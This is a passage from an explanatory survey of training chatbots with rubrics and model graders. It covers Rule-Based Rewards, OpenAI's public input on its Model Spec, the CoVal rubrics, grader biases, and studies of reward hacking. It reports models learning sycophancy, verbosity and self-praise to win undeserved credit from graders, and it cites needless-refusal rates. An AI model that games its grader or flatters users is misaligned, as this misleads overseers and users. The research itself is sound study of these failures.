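The combined score is a kind of average that gives needless refusals and forbidden answers equal weight. By that measure, the chatbot without safety training beats the one trained on human labels. But a developer who worries more about forbidden content could reasonably prefer the chatbot trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, that chatbot produced forbidden content in 0.2% of its answers, compared with about 4% for the one trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 31% for the one without safety training.

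Rule-Based Rewards therefore remove the loss of information between instructions and comparisons, and they depend less on the rater's taste. However, they leave a few researchers and one grader to interpret the policy. Mu and colleagues warn that this reduces human supervision and may magnify the grader's biases. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks whose rules are hard to list, such as writing a good essay. For such tasks, they suggest checks for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for the rest.

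### When the public disagrees with the Model Spec

A grader that applies a text faithfully also applies the text's mistakes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to find out where the public disagreed with the company's Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive topics, a participant ranked four answers and explained the ranking. Participants did not have to read the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, read it and ranked the same answers according to the text.

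People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals for the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes. The researcher noticed points the model missed, such as the importance participants placed on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading everything by hand becomes impractical with many more participants.

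OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some only clarified ambiguous wording, while others would have changed a principle. The company was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as a more permissive rule letting someone manipulate political opinion on a large scale.

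In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. Still, departures from the text led people to reread it, which is an important difference from ordinary preference data, where a departure either counts as an error or changes the model without anyone noticing.

The 80% agreement is harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. If so, part of the agreement may come from tastes the ranker shares with people rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

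### What the crowd's criteria predicted

The same participants also scored and wrote criteria, which OpenAI published in January 2026 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After ranking the four answers to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to +10 (an answer should do this). Participants could also add criteria. After removing unusable entries such as "I like this", the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

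The rubrics come in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict. For example, on the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion rewards arguments on both sides and another rewards a clear, one-sided stance. The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict, so it mostly reflects the majority view.

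In the full version, a criterion that an answer meets contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated +6 on average contributes 12 points (6 × 2), while one that a single participant wrote and rated +6 contributes 6 points. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible score.

To test whether the scores predict preferences, they recruited 982 people, including 297 new participants, to rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. One answer was the crowd's earlier favorite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it, one meant to meet more of the criteria and the other to be more helpful in general. When two answers had different scores, both new and returning participants preferred the higher-scoring one in a little over 60% of individual comparisons.

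How good that result is depends on how often the raters agreed with each other. Hitzig and colleagues plotted this rate as a line beside their results but gave no figure for it in the text. Suppose the same share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in every pair. No single score can then predict more than a share p of individual choices, and two raters agree in p² + (1 − p)² of cases. If two raters agreed only 55% of the time, the limit would be about 66%, and the rubrics' accuracy of a little over 60% would be close to it. If they agreed 73% of the time, as the raters for InstructGPT did, the limit would be about 84%, and the rubrics would fail to capture much of what people wanted. The prompts were deliberately contentious, so the true agreement rate is probably nearer the lower figure.

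The crowd's combined ranking is a clearer comparison for the scores because it averages out individual differences. The scores put two answers in the same order as the crowd in 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the short one. In the original study, the figures were only 61% and 58%, even though the people who supplied the criteria had also done the ranking. The two sets of answers differ in several ways, and Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Still, the low figures may mean that people ranked answers partly by qualities they didn't write down. The PRISM participants did something similar when they rewarded length, which the survey about their priorities hadn't mentioned.

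Rubrics can also bring back a preference for long answers by listing many criteria. The full list for the basic-income question includes the history of the idea, examples from other countries, statistics, and arguments for and against. The researchers note that an answer that met all the criteria would be too long. They warn that a chatbot trained on these scores could learn to write wordy checklists that meet the criteria only superficially, and they recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research.

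### Rubrics that rewarded agreement

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing because of its wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose audit of preference data found only a weak preference for agreement, tested this in a separate experiment. They suspected that a grader that puts a harmless-sounding value first would reward sycophancy.

The researchers started from 3,602 labels for values that a language model may express in conversation, such as empathy or analytical rigor. Claude 4 Sonnet estimated which of these values would lead a grader to favor sycophantic answers. For the 200 most promising values, it also judged whether a grader devoted to that value would choose a sycophantic answer or an appropriate one. From the values most strongly linked to sycophancy, the researchers selected 20 that were clearly different from one another, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

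Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics. The researchers asked it for criteria that fit each value and didn't mention sycophancy, yet many of the rubrics rewarded sycophantic answers. Under the rubric for supportiveness, the best answers validate the user's views and avoid expressing doubt. Under the rubric for social harmony, they "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Each value also had an opposite rubric, and the one for social harmony rewarded correcting the user even if that caused friction.

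The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on each of these 40 rubrics and on a neutral one. They then tested every version on 3,328 messages in which a user makes a claim and invites agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Wrongly agreed with the user |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized (average of 20) | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Opposite of the value (average of 20) | 36.9% |

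The gap between a value's rubric and its opposite was positive for all 20 values and averaged 2.95 percentage points. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at about 6 points. The average grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended, so longer training might have widened it further.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers used one small model and one training method, and chose the values because they expected an effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as intellectual objectivity.

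Even the opposite rubrics, which told the grader to reward corrections, reduced wrong agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric. Perhaps a model this small often can't recognize false claims, or the training was too short to change an established behavior. In either case, a developer shouldn't expect a sentence against flattery in a rubric to remove it from the model.

No rater's taste was involved in this experiment, and the grader roughly followed the written instructions, so the fault was in the text. A fault there is easier to find than one in thousands of recorded choices, which takes an audit, because anyone who reads the rubric for social harmony can object to the clause about users who are factually wrong.

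### What graders get wrong

Graders also respond to things unrelated to the quality of an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, lists several: the order of the criteria, the labels of the scores, the score attached to a reference answer, and an option's position in a list. Small changes in a rubric's wording can change a grader's verdict on whether the same model behavior is safe. Detailed rubrics improve the grading of reasoning tasks but can harm the grading of code when some criteria are irrelevant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether the wording of a criterion alone points to a verdict, whatever the answer contains.

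These biases matter more in training than in a one-time evaluation, because the chatbot gets thousands of chances to learn what the grader rewards. *Judging the Judges* trained the same small model five times on the same medical rubrics, changing only the grader. The scores below come from HealthBench, a test in which experts wrote rubrics for medical conversations. The table omits one of the five graders.

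| Grader during training | HealthBench score | Average answer (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

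The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which probably explains why the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored low. The rubrics were identical, so the differences in length come from the graders. They gave one rating for the whole rubric, so a general impression can affect the rating more than it would with separate checks.

The length penalty made answers less than half as long on average and slightly raised the score. In a separate comparison that allowed longer answers, averaging two graders' ratings gave a worse result than using the better grader alone, but discarding the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most gave 0.347, against 0.339 for the best single grader.

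### Learning to satisfy the grader

A chatbot can also exploit a grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits. For example, an answer that ends by claiming to have covered every risk might persuade a grader that it has.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this kind of credit is undeserved. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by the importance of the criteria, that all three models rejected.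 If a model gains credit worth 10 points and all three reject 4 of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak grader, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes:

- They accepted part of a requirement. If a criterion asks for two warning signs and the answer gives one, the grader may still mark it as met.
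- They credited something the answer only implied, such as a warning against driving when the answer merely mentions drowsiness.
- They accepted a related point instead of the required one, for example general advice about painkillers where the criterion asks about ibuprofen.

People often miss this kind of detail too, and Wen's raters made much the same mistake when they skimmed a long passage. A model grader doesn't tire, but in training it repeats the same mistake on every answer.

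Yang and colleagues, also led from Scale AI, found familiar over-optimization. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini as the grader and occasionally checked the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. On difficult medical prompts, the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Sonnet peaked at about 31% after 240 steps and then fell. In science, the score from Sonnet fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Sonnet has biases too, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and couldn't make them fall while GPT-4o mini's rose.

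Yang and colleagues suspect that the fixed text is part of the problem. If "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may earn those points on every prompt. To counter this, they drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns points every time. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

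Late in training, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept. The method delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, and it hardly changes a model's peak score. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a stronger grader could get much of the same benefit by stopping training earlier.

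### Points for what an answer contains

A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong graders compare models' answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. The graders preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. The gains from training were mainly in completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

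The researchers' formula allows negative weights for faults, such as a false claim or padding, but none of the rubrics in their data used one. An extra sentence could therefore earn points but never lose any. In the ibuprofen example, an answer could list extra painkillers, give the wrong dose for one, and keep its full score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that these gains went along with longer answers that make more claims, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

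The graders without a rubric give the kind of overall judgment that rubrics were meant to replace, so their preference doesn't prove that the untrained model was better. A complete medical answer may be worth some extra length, but a decline in factual correctness is much harder to defend. The rubric had replaced raters' unexplained taste for long answers with written criteria that also rewarded length. Adding criteria for falsehoods and padding is an obvious improvement, but the grader then has to recognize the falsehoods.

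### Giving the model the text itself

In all of these methods, the chatbot in training usually receives only the score, not the text behind it. Some developers also train models on the written rules. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, a reasoning model learns the text of safety policies and how to consult them before it answers. It can then apply those policies to cases no rater has judged. But it still has to interpret them, and if the grader misses the same problems the model does, training may reward a convenient interpretation.

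Mahmoud and colleagues offer some evidence that a chatbot's own probabilities can be used to track its progress in training. They had the chatbot write answers with the rubric in its system prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the chatbot already behaves as if it had read the rubric. In all four training runs, this measure correlated with the verdicts of the panel of three strong models at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, while the grader's own score kept rising. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training without paying for stronger graders. Because it compares the chatbot only with its own behavior under the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.
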